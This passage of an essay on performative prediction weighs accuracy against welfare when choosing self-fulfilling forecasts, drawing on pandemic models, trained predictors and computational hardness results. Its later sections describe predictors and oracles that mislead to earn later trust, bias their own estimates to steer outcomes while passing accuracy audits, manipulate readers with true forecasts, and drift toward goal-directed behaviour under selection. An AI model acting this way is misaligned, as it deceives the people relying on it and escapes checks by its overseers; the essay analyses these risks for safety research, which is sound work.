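For larger networks of players, the researchers trained neural networks to make the forecasts. Twenty players, a few with many neighbours and most with one or two, played games of 20 rounds. Cooperation cost 20% of the endowment, and the chance of disaster was 40%. The researchers trained some predictors for accuracy and others to maximise the number of safe groups, at a range of thresholds.

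The predictors trained for accuracy could forecast perfectly, but they produced very little cooperation except at the very low thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3. Those trained for welfare kept more groups safe but made less accurate forecasts. Even with welfare training, few groups were safe when the threshold was high but below 100%, probably because no forecast could have saved them all.

Góis and colleagues also trained predictors for both goals at once, using a threshold of 0.5, and plotted the resulting trade-off curve, known as a Pareto front. Along the curve, greater accuracy comes with fewer safe groups. A developer could therefore choose a compromise between the two goals. A similar experiment on a grid of 16 players produced much the same pattern.

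The results hardly changed when the researchers gave the accuracy-trained predictor full information about how players would react. Retraining takes no account of the forecast's influence, but this explains little of the low cooperation. A developer who wants only accuracy therefore gains little here from having the predictor account for its own influence.

On their own, graph neural networks could forecast perfectly but could not promote cooperation. These models give identical forecasts for players in identical positions, so they can't bring about cooperation when it requires one of two such players to pay and the other not to.

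The results about welfare are weaker evidence than the results about accuracy:

- The welfare-trained predictor had the players' decision rule, and the rule by which they update their trust, built into its training. When the researchers hid the forecast's effect on trust from it, cooperation peaked at around 0.4 and then fell to around 0.1. Nobody has a formula of this kind for real people.
- Training was unstable, and the researchers reported the best result from 200 passes. The trade-off curve is made up of the best combinations that turned up along the way, so it shows what is possible more than what a developer could count on.
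- The players are selfish calculators who never talk to each other, make promises or feel guilty. All of those things could help a real group to cooperate without any forecast.

### The dispute over pandemic models

Philosophers of science had already been arguing, mostly because of COVID-19, about whether to judge a forecast by its effects. On 16 March 2020 the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which warned that the epidemic would overwhelm Britain's National Health Service within weeks unless the government took drastic action. White (2021) recounts in *how models change the world and what we should do about it* that the government abruptly changed course in the following days and introduced many restrictions.

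Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argue in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* that the report influenced more than ministers. The government's scientific advisers had been offering several possible measures, but two days after they first discussed the Imperial paper, they made a single recommendation, to close schools at once. The model may also have changed the behaviour of people who saw its graphs in the news, though the evidence for this is more speculative. Such an effect would complicate the modelling, because the results depend heavily on how well social distancing is assumed to work. How well it actually works depends partly on how much the published results frighten people.

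Donal Khosrowi, who also co-wrote that paper, later set out two responses in *Managing performative models* (2023). *Mitigation* means building people's reactions into the model so that the published forecast comes out right. Philosophers and economists call this endogenising the effect, and in the startup example it means searching for a fixed point. *Appraisal* means judging a model partly by the effects of publishing it, such as whether fewer people died. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare this to how people judge a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack if he keeps smoking and drinking. Nobody thinks less of the doctor if the patient changes his habits and lives.

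Góis and colleagues match mitigation with their accuracy-maximiser and appraisal with their welfare-maximiser, but the second match doesn't really work. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, quotes Khosrowi as calling appraisal "backward-looking", and van Basshuysen and colleagues would consider a model's effects only when judging its past use. They write that "there should be no wishful modelling" when scientists build, select or release a model, which rules out training a predictor to produce good outcomes.

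It is doubtful that anyone can keep to the rule, though. Ortmann points out that a doctor gives such a warning because she expects it to change what the patient does. A scientist also misleads people if she foresees that a forecast will fulfil itself but publishes it as if the outcome were inevitable.

#### Does choosing by effects impose the modeller's values?

The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard, whose 2022 reply Ortmann discusses, think changing the world is never a legitimate purpose for a model. Reasonable people disagreed about whether the benefits of pandemic restrictions outweighed the harms. A modeller who publishes an unlikely worst case to frighten people into staying at home decides that question for them without telling them. Winsberg and Harvard think modellers should offer projections, which describe what would happen under stated conditions, and leave the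 decision to others.

Report 9 largely did this. Its most alarming curves showed what would happen without stronger measures, so they weren't wrong when the government took such measures and the epidemic went differently. Many people still took them for failed predictions. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the government's reluctance to order the short lockdown its advisers were calling for in autumn 2020. Modellers can lose trust even when they were right, whereas trust in the game falls only when a forecast was a poor guide to what happened.

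Projections also do little for Ann, Ben and Carla. A projection might show that Ann should pay if exactly one of the others does, but she already knows that. She has no idea which one will, and only a forecast can provide that information. Ortmann makes a related point about bank runs, where no single customer decides whether a run happens and the outcome depends on what many people expect of each other.

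Khosrowi's safeguard is that modellers should make the same choices whatever they think of the likely social outcomes. That would stop a scientist from skewing a forecast towards a favoured policy. But in the game with 100 players, it would also stop a developer from choosing a starting forecast because it is one of the 10²⁹ good ones. If the developer picked the starting forecast at random and then retrained, nobody would cooperate.

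#### Does accuracy avoid the problem?

The usual reply to Winsberg and Harvard is that a modeller who cares only about accuracy also imposes values. Khosrowi argues that the decision to endogenise is value-laden, and Góis and colleagues conclude from their game that accuracy alone is not neutral.

*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, by Zezulka and Genin, discusses an algorithm trained on hospital records that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Their risk was low only because doctors had always sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors began sending low-risk patients home, more of the asthmatics would die, and the forecast would be badly wrong. Suppose the modellers then try to account for how doctors will respond. A forecast of high risk would also be wrong, because the patients would get intensive care and mostly survive.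 Only an intermediate forecast would come true, so a modeller who put accuracy ahead of patients' survival would choose it, even though it would lead to intermediate care and more deaths than necessary.

Zezulka and Genin would have the modeller predict what would happen to the patient under each treatment, rather than choose a forecast to steer the decision. Doctors and caseworkers who suspect that someone is choosing forecasts to influence them will start to second-guess the numbers. A forecast with one side's values built in also doesn't help people who are still arguing about which values to adopt. Predicting the outcome of each option suits a hospital, where one doctor makes the decision, much better than a crowd of people all trying to guess what the others will do.

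Choosing forecasts by accuracy has moral consequences, but that doesn't show that choosing by welfare is better. A coin toss can also lead to better or worse outcomes, but people often accept one because nobody can rig it in favour of a friend. Someone could likewise defend accuracy as a rule that is hard to abuse, while admitting that it sometimes has bad results.

The objection about imposed values is also much stronger in some cases than in others. In the chain, and in Winsberg and Harvard's example of an exaggerated worst case, the forecaster must mislead to get the better outcome. In the triangle, the better forecast is completely true and leaves all three players better off, so it is hard to think of a moral view that would favour universal defection. Disagreement starts over which two should pay, since Ann, Ben and Carla would each prefer a forecast that names the other two.

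## How a welfare rule would choose, and what it would need to know

When Ann, Ben and Carla were all neighbours, a predictor could help them with a true forecast, but in the chain it could help them only by misleading Ben. "Let the predictor choose by welfare" can therefore mean several rules that differ in how much falsehood they permit.

### Three rules that treat the truth differently

Let W(q) be the value of a situation in which the event has probability q, by whatever measure the designers chose. In the founder's example, suppose only her success counts, so W(q) = q.

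- Under the *welfare rule*, the oracle chooses only among self-fulfilling forecasts. It picks the p that maximises W(g(p)), subject to g(p) = p.
- Under the *unrestricted rule*, it picks the p that maximises W(g(p)), true or not.
- Under the *weighted rule*, it picks the p that maximises W(g(p)) − λ(p − g(p))², where λ is the price of inaccuracy.

An oracle that follows the welfare rule tells the founder that her chance of success is 0.9, and that forecast is accurate. Under the unrestricted rule, the oracle announces 1, and her chance becomes 0.95. This raises her chance by five percentage points, but the forecast overstates it by five points, and investors who take the forecast literally lose their money one time in twenty.

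The weighted rule sounds like a sensible compromise, but it never gives her an honest answer:

| Price of inaccuracy, λ | Oracle announces | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.907 | 0.905 |

A penalty weight of λ = 100 is already severe, since a forecast ten points off would cancel the whole value of a certain success. The oracle still exaggerates because the penalty depends on the square of the gap between forecast and result, which is tiny when the gap is small. Announcing 0.91 instead of 0.9 raises the founder's chances by about 0.8 points and opens a gap of only about 0.2 points, so the gain is more than ten times the penalty. No finite weight removes the exaggeration entirely.

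Developers could make this worse by measuring accuracy with expected squared error, the usual training loss, instead of the gap between forecast and result. The oracle would announce 1 at every λ, because 1 gives the founder her best chance and ties for the lowest expected loss. The predictors that Góis and colleagues trained for welfare, alone or mixed with accuracy, could also give misleading forecasts.

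Only the welfare rule requires a true forecast, and only if g(p) = p must hold exactly. Any working oracle needs some tolerance, because nobody can measure people's reactions exactly. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the founder's oracle could announce just over 0.93. With a tolerance of five points, it could announce 1, and the welfare rule would be the same as the unrestricted one.

In an example from Perdomo, the oracle's options depend on how much forecast error the designers tolerate. People's reactions make the event one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. No single number comes exactly true, so a welfare rule that requires exact accuracy leaves the oracle with nothing to announce. If the designers allow an error of one percentage point, the oracle may announce any number from 0 to 1. If W favours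 the event, the oracle will then announce 1, which makes the event 99% likely.

### The rule in five steps

To follow the welfare rule, the oracle (or a program around it) would have to:

1. estimate g(p) for every forecast p that it might announce;
2. find every p at which g(p) = p;
3. discard the unstable fixed points;
4. score the remaining ones with W;
5. announce the one with the highest score.

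The choice is quick in the founder's case. Heitzig's formula gives three self-fulfilling forecasts: 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The oracle drops 0.8 as unstable and chooses 0.9 over 0.1 because it gives higher welfare. But Heitzig made up the formula, and a real oracle would need a source for its reaction map.

### No one tests an unannounced forecast

Suppose an oracle has served thousands of startups like the founder's, and retraining has settled its forecast at 0.1. One in ten of these startups succeeds. This record is excellent evidence that g(0.1) is 0.1, but it provides almost no evidence about g(0.9), because no founder has ever heard a forecast of 0.9. Even if the engineers knew that the curve always rises and that its slope never exceeds 1.33, which is about its true maximum, they could conclude only that g(0.9) is between 0.1 and 1.

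Heitzig lists as an open problem how to estimate the reaction to reports the oracle doesn't make, since we only see the outcome of the one it does make. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that, for machine-learning models generally, data gathered under one model may reveal nothing about how another would perform once deployed.

The oracle could try other forecasts and observe the results. To learn g(0.9) to within about one percentage point, it would have to announce 0.9 to about 3,600 similar startups, and that would give it only one point on the curve. It would also be announcing numbers without knowing whether they were true, which an honest oracle isn't supposed to do. The experiment would also harm some founders. A founder who hears 0.2 has a 15% chance of success, compared with 40% if the oracle had said nothing.

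Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more efficient search, which Jagadeesan and colleagues proposed in 2022. After each deployment, developers can see all the data that a model has produced, so they can calculate how any other model would have scored on the same data. They remain uncertain only about how people would change their behaviour in response to the other model. This advantage disappears if W depends only on what happens to people. The startups in the record have already succeeded or failed, and imagining a different forecast doesn't change their welfare, so everything developers want to know depends on how behaviour would change.

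Developers might be able to use old records instead. The 2022 paper *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* investigates when observational data are enough to identify the effect of a prediction on the outcome. If an oracle gave high forecasts to strong startups and low forecasts to weak ones, the high forecasts would be followed by more successes even if nobody had read them. To separate the effect of the forecast from the strength of the company, developers need cases in which similar founders heard different forecasts, or an assumption that lets them estimate the effect without such cases.

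Developers could also simulate the investors. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that developers who know the reactions well enough to write an efficient simulation can train on it for as long as they like without affecting the real world. This seems reasonable for drivers choosing between two roads. But if investors have never heard a forecast of 0.9 from this oracle, the simulation would be based on a guess about how they would react.

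Some mistakes in the estimates are also less likely to be corrected than others. If the oracle wrongly classifies 0.95 as self-fulfilling, it will announce 0.95 and, after enough startups, the results will reveal the mistake. But if it wrongly classifies 0.9 as not self-fulfilling, it will keep announcing 0.1, which will keep coming true. An auditor who compares forecasts with results can therefore confirm that the forecasts were accurate, but can't confirm that the oracle chose the best self-fulfilling forecast, which is a serious gap because the rule is meant to do exactly that.

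### Searching for the fixed points

Even if the oracle knows how people would react to any announcement, it must still find the fixed points. Finding one is easy when the forecast is a single probability and the reaction curve is continuous. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so the oracle can check the midpoint, keep the half that must contain a crossing, and repeat. Twenty rounds locate a fixed point to within a millionth.

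Finding all the self-fulfilling forecasts takes more care. If the founder's oracle checked only the forecasts 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, it would find that the result is above the forecast at 0 and below it at the other four. It would detect only one crossing of the diagonal, below 0.25, and miss both hopeful forecasts. A finer grid solves this problem with little computation when the forecast is a single number. But many forecasts come in groups in which each forecast affects the others, such as the profits of every company in a market. With ten such forecasts and a hundred possible values for each, the grid has 10²⁰ points.

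A cleverer method may not exist. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, settled how hard it is to find even one stable point. Their result depends on the quantity

ρ = Lβ/α

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this ratio in their condition for retraining to settle, writing ε for L and γ for α. Retraining is sure to settle when ρ is below 1. For a single probability and squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of the reaction map.

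Anagnostides and colleagues instead use ε for a tolerance. They call a model *ε-performatively stable* if, on the data it produces, moving towards any other permitted model would reduce the loss by at most ε, judging by the slope of the loss at the current model. They prove that finding such a model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only 1 + O(ε), meaning that it exceeds 1 by no more than a constant times the tolerance. This holds even if the loss is squared error and the data shift linearly with the model. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. PPAD-complete problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, are the hardest in the class and probably have no efficient algorithm.

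The constant is about 68, so at a tolerance of 0.001 the hard cases can appear once ρ reaches about 1.07. The slope of the founder's curve gets as high as 1.33. Efficient methods still work when ρ is only slightly above 1, and Anagnostides and colleagues describe the change from easy to hard as a sharp phase transition.

There is also a proven lower bound that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. If an algorithm can learn about the public only by submitting a model and seeing what retraining would turn it into, then in the worst case the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the model.

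These are worst cases, and finding a stable point for a real public may be much easier. In low dimensions the search is hard only if the developers demand extreme precision, so a single forecast like the founder's avoids the problem. When ρ is below 1, the search is easy, but there is only one stable point, so the oracle has nothing to choose between. Several can exist only when ρ is 1 or more, where the search can become intractable. The theorem concerns finding any stable point, and finding the best one is at least as hard because the best one is itself a stable point.

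The efficient methods of Perdomo, and of Farina and Perdomo, randomise among many models and return whatever stable mixture results. They can produce a forecast that holds up, but they are little help in finding the one with the highest W.

The computation is also hard if forecasts don't have to be honest. In *strategic classification*, a decision-maker publishes a rule for sorting people, and people spend money or effort to change their features to be sorted favourably. Finding the rule that works best after people react is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues show that there is probably no efficient way to find even a rule that can't be improved by changing one person's label.

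### Discarding and scoring

It isn't obvious that the oracle should discard unstable fixed points. If it announces 0.8 once and never revises it, 0.8 comes true just as 0.9 would. Instability matters only if the oracle keeps updating its forecast, so the third step protects an oracle that publishes daily but might make a one-off forecaster discard its best option. For example, if W also counted the money that investors lose when a startup fails, 0.8 could score higher than 0.9 because it would attract less investment.

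Stability also gives only limited protection against bad estimates. If the oracle's estimate of the founder's curve is one point too high or too low, its estimate of the low fixed point moves by about two points. On a straight-line approximation, its estimate of the tipping point at 0.8 moves by about six points and its estimate of the hopeful forecast at 0.9 by about five, so the hopeful forecast is nearly as hard to locate as the tipping point. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the curve rises less than half a point above the diagonal. If the oracle's estimate is half a point too low, the estimated curve stays below the diagonal there, and the oracle finds neither of these two fixed points.

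Scoring is simple in the founder's case only because W was her chance of success, which the oracle was already forecasting. If W also includes investors' losses or employees' health, the oracle must predict those for every candidate too, and it has no more evidence about them than about g. Choosing the candidate with the highest estimated score also introduces a bias, because that score is likely to be an overestimate even if the oracle's errors average out to zero. All this assumes that W is the right measure of welfare, which is a separate problem.

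### When readers only half believe the forecast

The last step is to announce the number, and so far everyone has believed it. But investors may discount what an oracle tells them, especially if they know that it picks the rosiest forecast it can defend. Suppose they put a weight t on the announcement p and the remaining 1 − t on the baseline of 0.4. They then act as if the oracle had announced

q = tp + (1 − t) × 0.4

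and the forecast comes true if g(q) = p. Putting the two equations together gives the level of trust at which a true forecast leads readers to act on q:

t = (q − 0.4) / (g(q) − 0.4)

For a hopeful forecast, q must be between 0.8 and 0.9, the only range above the baseline where the curve is on or above the diagonal. The fraction is smallest near q = 0.85, where g(q) is about 0.8546 and the fraction is 0.45/0.4546, or about 0.99. If trust is below about 0.99, no hopeful forecast comes true.

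| Weight on the announcement, t | Self-fulfilling forecasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.90 |
| 0.995 | 0.10, 0.82, 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.86 |
| 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |

When trust falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the welfare rule's answer falls from 0.86 to 0.11, although W and the founder's company haven't changed. The oracle announces 0.11 because it is the only true forecast left. The threshold is the same if believers and sceptics are separate groups, so that the chance of success is t × g(p) + (1 − t) × 0.4.

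If the oracle announced 0.9 anyway, her chance at t = 0.98 would be 0.892, an error of less than one point. At t = 0.9 it would be about 0.855, so the forecast would be wrong by four or five points, but the only true forecast would leave her with a 13% chance. Requiring the true forecast would lower her chance by more than 70 points to avoid an error of less than five. A designer will therefore want to allow some tolerance, but that lets the oracle drift towards the unrestricted rule. If the oracle instead keeps correcting itself, the forecast falls from 0.9, slowly at first, until it reaches the low fixed point.

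The threshold of 0.99 comes from the shape of this curve, which barely rises above the diagonal between 0.8 and 0.9. If a fully believed forecast of 0.85 produced a 90% chance of success instead of 85.5%, the hopeful forecasts would remain self-fulfilling until t fell to 0.9 or lower. If it produced a 95% chance, they would remain so until t fell to 0.82 or lower. The example shows that a hopeful forecast can stop being self-fulfilling well before most readers stop believing it. But nobody has measured such a curve for a real oracle, so we can't infer from the example how much trust a welfare rule needs in practice.

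### One predictor for many objectives

Even with a perfect reaction map, somebody has to supply W, and it would be convenient if the people who train the predictor didn't have to. Kim and Perdomo's *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2023) makes a proposal of this kind. It shows how to train one predictor, called a *performative omnipredictor*, that serves many objectives, including conflicting ones.

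In their setting, a yes-or-no outcome depends on a person's features and on which of a finite set of decisions someone makes. The predictor estimates the probability of the outcome under each decision. Perdomo later described the standard it has to meet, which is that a set of statistical tests can't distinguish its estimates from real outcomes. Each test pairs one objective from a chosen family with one decision rule from a benchmark set, and checks whether the estimates give the same average result as reality. If the estimates pass, anyone with an objective from the family can use them to work out the best decision without retraining the predictor.

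In the school district example, forecasting can be kept quite separate from the choice of W. A school can either tutor a student or not, and the predictor estimates, say, an 80% chance of graduation with tutoring and 20% without. A district that wants as many graduates as possible and one that must watch its budget can use the same two estimates to reach different decisions, so the predictor doesn't need information about either district's values.

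The founder's case is harder because the announcement is itself the decision. An omnipredictor would supply a table with the chance of success after each possible announcement, much like the table made from Heitzig's formula. The founder would choose the row that is best for her, which is the false announcement of 1, and a competitor would choose the row that is worst for her, which is the false announcement of 0. They would choose false announcements because picking the best decision for an objective is the same as applying the unrestricted rule. The welfare rule requires adding the condition g(p) = p before applying an objective. The founder would then pick 0.9 and the competitor 0.1.

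So the proposal removes W from training, provided W belongs to the family of objectives the designers tested for. But somebody must still either announce a forecast of 0.9 and see what happens, or assume something about the investors. The guarantee also concerns averages over a population, so the table could pass every test and still be wrong about this founder.

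## How permission to choose can become manipulation

Whoever picks the forecast largely decides whether the founder's company survives, and neither she nor her competitor would have to lie to get the outcome they wanted. An oracle allowed to choose forecasts by welfare has this power over everyone who consults it. It might learn to use the power for ends nobody gave it, and some would say it manipulates people even if it uses the power well.

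### Any selection rule is a lever

In 1954, Herbert Simon noted that the vote could confirm a published election forecast even though publishing it had changed the winner.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to AI in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* summarises it as the story of a forecasting machine that is supposed to be as accurate as possible and ends up interfering with the world. Stocks rise when the machine forecasts that they will, and many people vote according to its forecasts. One character keeps thinking of George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, which in the story would happen because it is easy to predict, not because anyone is cruel.

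Demski went further in the comments under John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), a response to the story. He wrote that a machine that explicitly searches for self-fulfilling forecasts creates "handles" for optimising the world, because something has to select which forecast to make true, even if only at random. A machine that doesn't search has no such handles, but it may still arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast. Demski's example is a person who often asks the machine what they will do and tends to do whatever it forecasts. The machine learns to give the forecasts that work best as suggestions, the person's behaviour becomes more regular, and the two settle into a pattern that neither was looking for.

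Heitzig turned this into an objection to all selection rules. A rule for picking among self-fulfilling forecasts is "a lever it could learn to pull", because it leaves the oracle some discretion, which a capable system could use to bring about outcomes it prefers.

Even a rule as rigid as "announce the highest fixed point" can be manipulated. Once someone knows the reaction map, the rule leaves nothing to decide, but the oracle is the one that estimates the map. If its estimate of the founder's curve is half a point too low, both hopeful forecasts disappear from the list. An oracle that wanted her to fail could therefore bias its estimate and still follow the rule exactly. A welfare rule gives the oracle more estimates to bias, since the oracle must also predict how well off everyone would be after forecasts it never announces.

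An oracle's power to shape outcomes grows quickly with the number of questions it answers. If it answers 20 unrelated questions, each with two self-fulfilling forecasts, it can choose among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, and all 20 forecasts will be accurate in each one. If the questions come from 20 startups like the founder's, and the oracle ignores the tipping point at 0.8, it can set the expected number of successes as low as 2 or as high as 18. Checking its accuracy would not reveal that it had favored one outcome, because self-fulfilling forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected squared error.

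A welfare measure removes only some of this freedom. Suppose there is only enough money to back ten of the 20 companies. There are 184,756 ways to give ten founders the hopeful forecast and ten the bleak one. If W counts only successes, all of these score the same, so something other than W has to determine which founders get the money.

The argument applies only where people follow forecasts closely enough that more than one forecast would come true if announced. An oracle that forecasts rain can't choose between outcomes this way, because its forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

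### Ranking finished forecasts or training on welfare

Engineers could let a predictor choose by welfare in two very different ways. They could build a *ranked predictor* by training it for accuracy, stopping training, and then having an ordinary program rank its self-fulfilling forecasts by W. Or they could build a *welfare-trained predictor* by training the predictor itself to give answers that lead to a high W.

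Both might tell the founder 0.9. But the ranked predictor takes her investors' reactions as it finds them, whereas training on W rewards anything the predictor does that raises W, even if it has little to do with forecasting:

- It gains if people depend on it more. Investors who do less research of their own follow its forecasts more closely, which makes the reaction curve steeper. A question with one self-fulfilling forecast may then acquire a second, better one.
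- It gains from being trusted later. The founder's hopeful forecasts come true only if investors trust them almost completely, so a predictor that will advise many founders has good reason to build up a reputation first. It could do this without becoming any better at forecasting. A commenter on the *Real-Life Examples* post points out that a forecasting firm could learn to ask questions that look harder than they are.
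- It gains from its choice of words. Suppose a few encouraging sentences around the number make the founder's success one percentage point more likely, whatever the number is. Her hopeful fixed point then moves from 0.90 to about 0.93, because investors respond to the higher forecast as well as to the encouragement.

In Ann, Ben and Carla's game, the welfare-maximising predictor made every group fail so that Ben would trust its next misleading forecast.

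A system that picks its outputs for their effect on a goal, and gives up something now to achieve more later, is a goal-directed agent, even if it only answers questions. People wanted oracles so that they would not have to build such an agent. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, makes this point about an oracle that forecasts the stock market, where forecasts of rising and falling prices can each come true. Ideally the oracle would choose the forecast that is better for humanity. But its designers would then have to specify a goal that matches what people really want, which is the same problem that designers of an AI that acts directly on the world face.

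This objection also applies to a ranked predictor, because the program around it chooses by consequences too. But a bad W can do more harm through a welfare-trained predictor. If W left out investors' losses, the program around a ranked predictor might announce 0.9 where 0.8 would have been better. A welfare-trained predictor with the same W could use every answer it wrote to persuade investors to risk more and more money.

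### How a ranked predictor could drift

A ranked predictor stays harmless in this respect only if nothing about W feeds back into the predictor. For a design in which a separate search selects the report, Heitzig similarly requires that no gradient flow back through the choice of fixed point. That blocks the most direct way for W to shape the predictor, but developers also influence a predictor when they decide which version to keep.

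Suppose a company tests ten versions of a ranked predictor, each on 100 startups whose investors' trust is 0.98. Nine versions find the only true forecast, 0.11. The tenth slightly overestimates the investors' enthusiasm, wrongly classifies 0.9 as self-fulfilling, and announces it. About 89 of its founders succeed, compared with about 11 for each of the other versions. Its forecast is wrong by less than one percentage point, far too little to detect in 100 results. If the company keeps the version whose customers do best, it keeps the one that made the mistake, and so selects the predictor for W even though nobody trained it on W.

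In Demski's story, training selects for a strategic cluster of connections inside the machine because it produces useful forecasts, and the cluster manipulates some outputs for its own purposes. That part is fiction, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed experimentally that selection can lead even very simple learners to change what they are supposed to predict. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and they looked for changes in training that would reveal such incentives.

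In one test, a learner repeatedly forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest forecast is zero for each. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. This exaggeration adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and reduces error only later. Learners with ordinary training almost never exaggerated. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best performers. In large populations, the learners often came to exaggerate, even though each one's own training still counted only the current round.

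A second test used a game in which a learner can give up some reward now to get more in the next round. The researchers set the learners to maximise immediate reward only, so they should never have made this investment. Population-based training again changed their behaviour. But Q-learning, a standard method, also kept investing 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, without any selection between learners. Setting a system to maximise immediate reward is apparently not enough to make it short-sighted.

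Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles its readers will click on. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, and it also changed readers' interests more and faster. It increased these changes only among predictors that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak predictors are less likely to find ways to change readers' interests.

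The researchers tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates learners through different copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it made. For the founder's oracle, this would mean moving each version to new clients before it could benefit from the trust it had built. Context swapping reduced bad behaviour in the two tests to nearly its original level but did not work well in the news simulation.

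These were toy environments, and in the tests of prediction the researchers selected learners for accuracy, not for W. Selection for W should have a similar effect, since the effect requires only a score that depends on what the forecasts caused. A later paper, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), extends the warning to powerful models. The incentive could return if developers build models by some process other than gradient-based updating, even if nobody runs a gradient through a forecast's effects on the world.

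Rubi and Johannes think it is at least plausible that many training procedures produce oracles that consider each forecast in isolation, but they don't know how to make this more likely. Some proposed training methods exclude the consequences of released answers from the learning signal. To prevent the drift described here, developers would also have to ignore those consequences when deciding which version of the predictor to keep.

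### What people do when an AI has predicted them

Manipulation by forecast is a serious danger only if people react strongly to AI predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this on 1,305 people in four online studies, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory.

Participants could take Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. The researchers told participants that the contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone. Participants did not learn the prediction until they had chosen.

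In the largest study, with 601 people, about 15% gave up the sure dollar when a random device had filled Box B, compared with 42–45% when they thought an AI had predicted their choice. Another study used made-up decisions about job interviews, phone plans and freelance work. Participants made the equivalent choice 10.6% of the time without a prediction, 26.7% with a prediction by an AI and 36.6% with one by human experts, so the effect is not limited to AI.

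In the fourth study, 201 people completed five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted that 100 of them would take only Box B and that the other 101 would take both boxes. The overall share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, even though the AI never changed its prediction for anyone.

Naito and Shirado consider this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but participants may simply have learned from their payoffs. The rise came mainly from the group for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. Their Box B was empty every time, so anyone who took it alone got nothing, and more and more of them took both boxes to get the dollar. People might have learned to do this just as quickly if Box B had always been empty for some other reason. The fourth study had no group with a random device, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.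 Participants didn't trust the AI more as it became more accurate, and their estimates of how often it would be right stayed at about 58%.

The study also differs from the founder's situation, because no algorithm made predictions and nobody heard a forecast before choosing. The results therefore can't show how people's behaviour varies with the number an oracle announces. They do show that merely believing an AI has made a prediction can change what people do.

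These studies also suggest that a real reaction map would be hard to model. Even people who treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted should give up the dollar only if they think the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants in the largest study put its accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who gave up the dollar rated it about as accurate as those who didn't. Their stated trust in the AI therefore doesn't explain their behaviour, which counts against formulas that predict reactions from a single trust variable.

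By the last round, the fixed policy of always predicting both boxes was right about 69% of the time and left participants with at most $1. The other fixed policy, always predicting Box B alone, was right only about half the time but paid them at least $3. A developer who selected for accuracy would therefore keep the policy that made people poorer, while one who selected for participants' earnings would keep the less accurate policy.

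### Can a true forecast manipulate people?

Defenders of the welfare rule can reply that a self-fulfilling forecast is true, so an oracle that announces one deceives nobody.

The reply works only if manipulation requires deception. Cohen (2018) rejects that view in *Manipulation and Deception*. People often manipulate each other's emotions openly, sometimes with the target's cooperation, and an advertisement can be manipulative without being deceptive. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that need not involve false statements, such as constant nagging, or drawing someone's attention to a feature of an option that they fear and heightening the fear. It also lists peer pressure, which closely resembles a forecast that everyone else will withdraw their money.

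A true forecast can also mislead people about the evidence behind it. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) describes a 1960s experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave an intelligence test to the children in an elementary school. They told teachers that the test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable intellectual gains, but they had picked those pupils, about 20% of the children, at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more than the others on the same test. Later reviewers warned against overstating such effects, but to the extent that the forecast came true, it was because the researchers had deceived the teachers about where it came from.

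The founder's investors are in a similar position. The company has a baseline chance of 0.4, and a forecast of 0.9 is accurate only because investors believe it. An investor who reads that forecast will probably take it as a judgment of the company itself, and so draw a false conclusion from an accurate number.

Philosophers would disagree about whether this is manipulation. Radim Bělohrad, whose argument Cohen reconstructs in a later article, holds that manipulation always involves deception because manipulators are never open about their real intentions. By that standard, the oracle manipulates investors if they think it is describing the company's prospects when it is choosing them. Robert Noggle's more permissive account treats manipulation as an attempt to make people believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks they shouldn't. By this definition, the oracle isn't manipulating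 investors if it wants them to believe a true forecast of 0.9, but it is if it wants them to mistake that forecast for evidence of a strong company.

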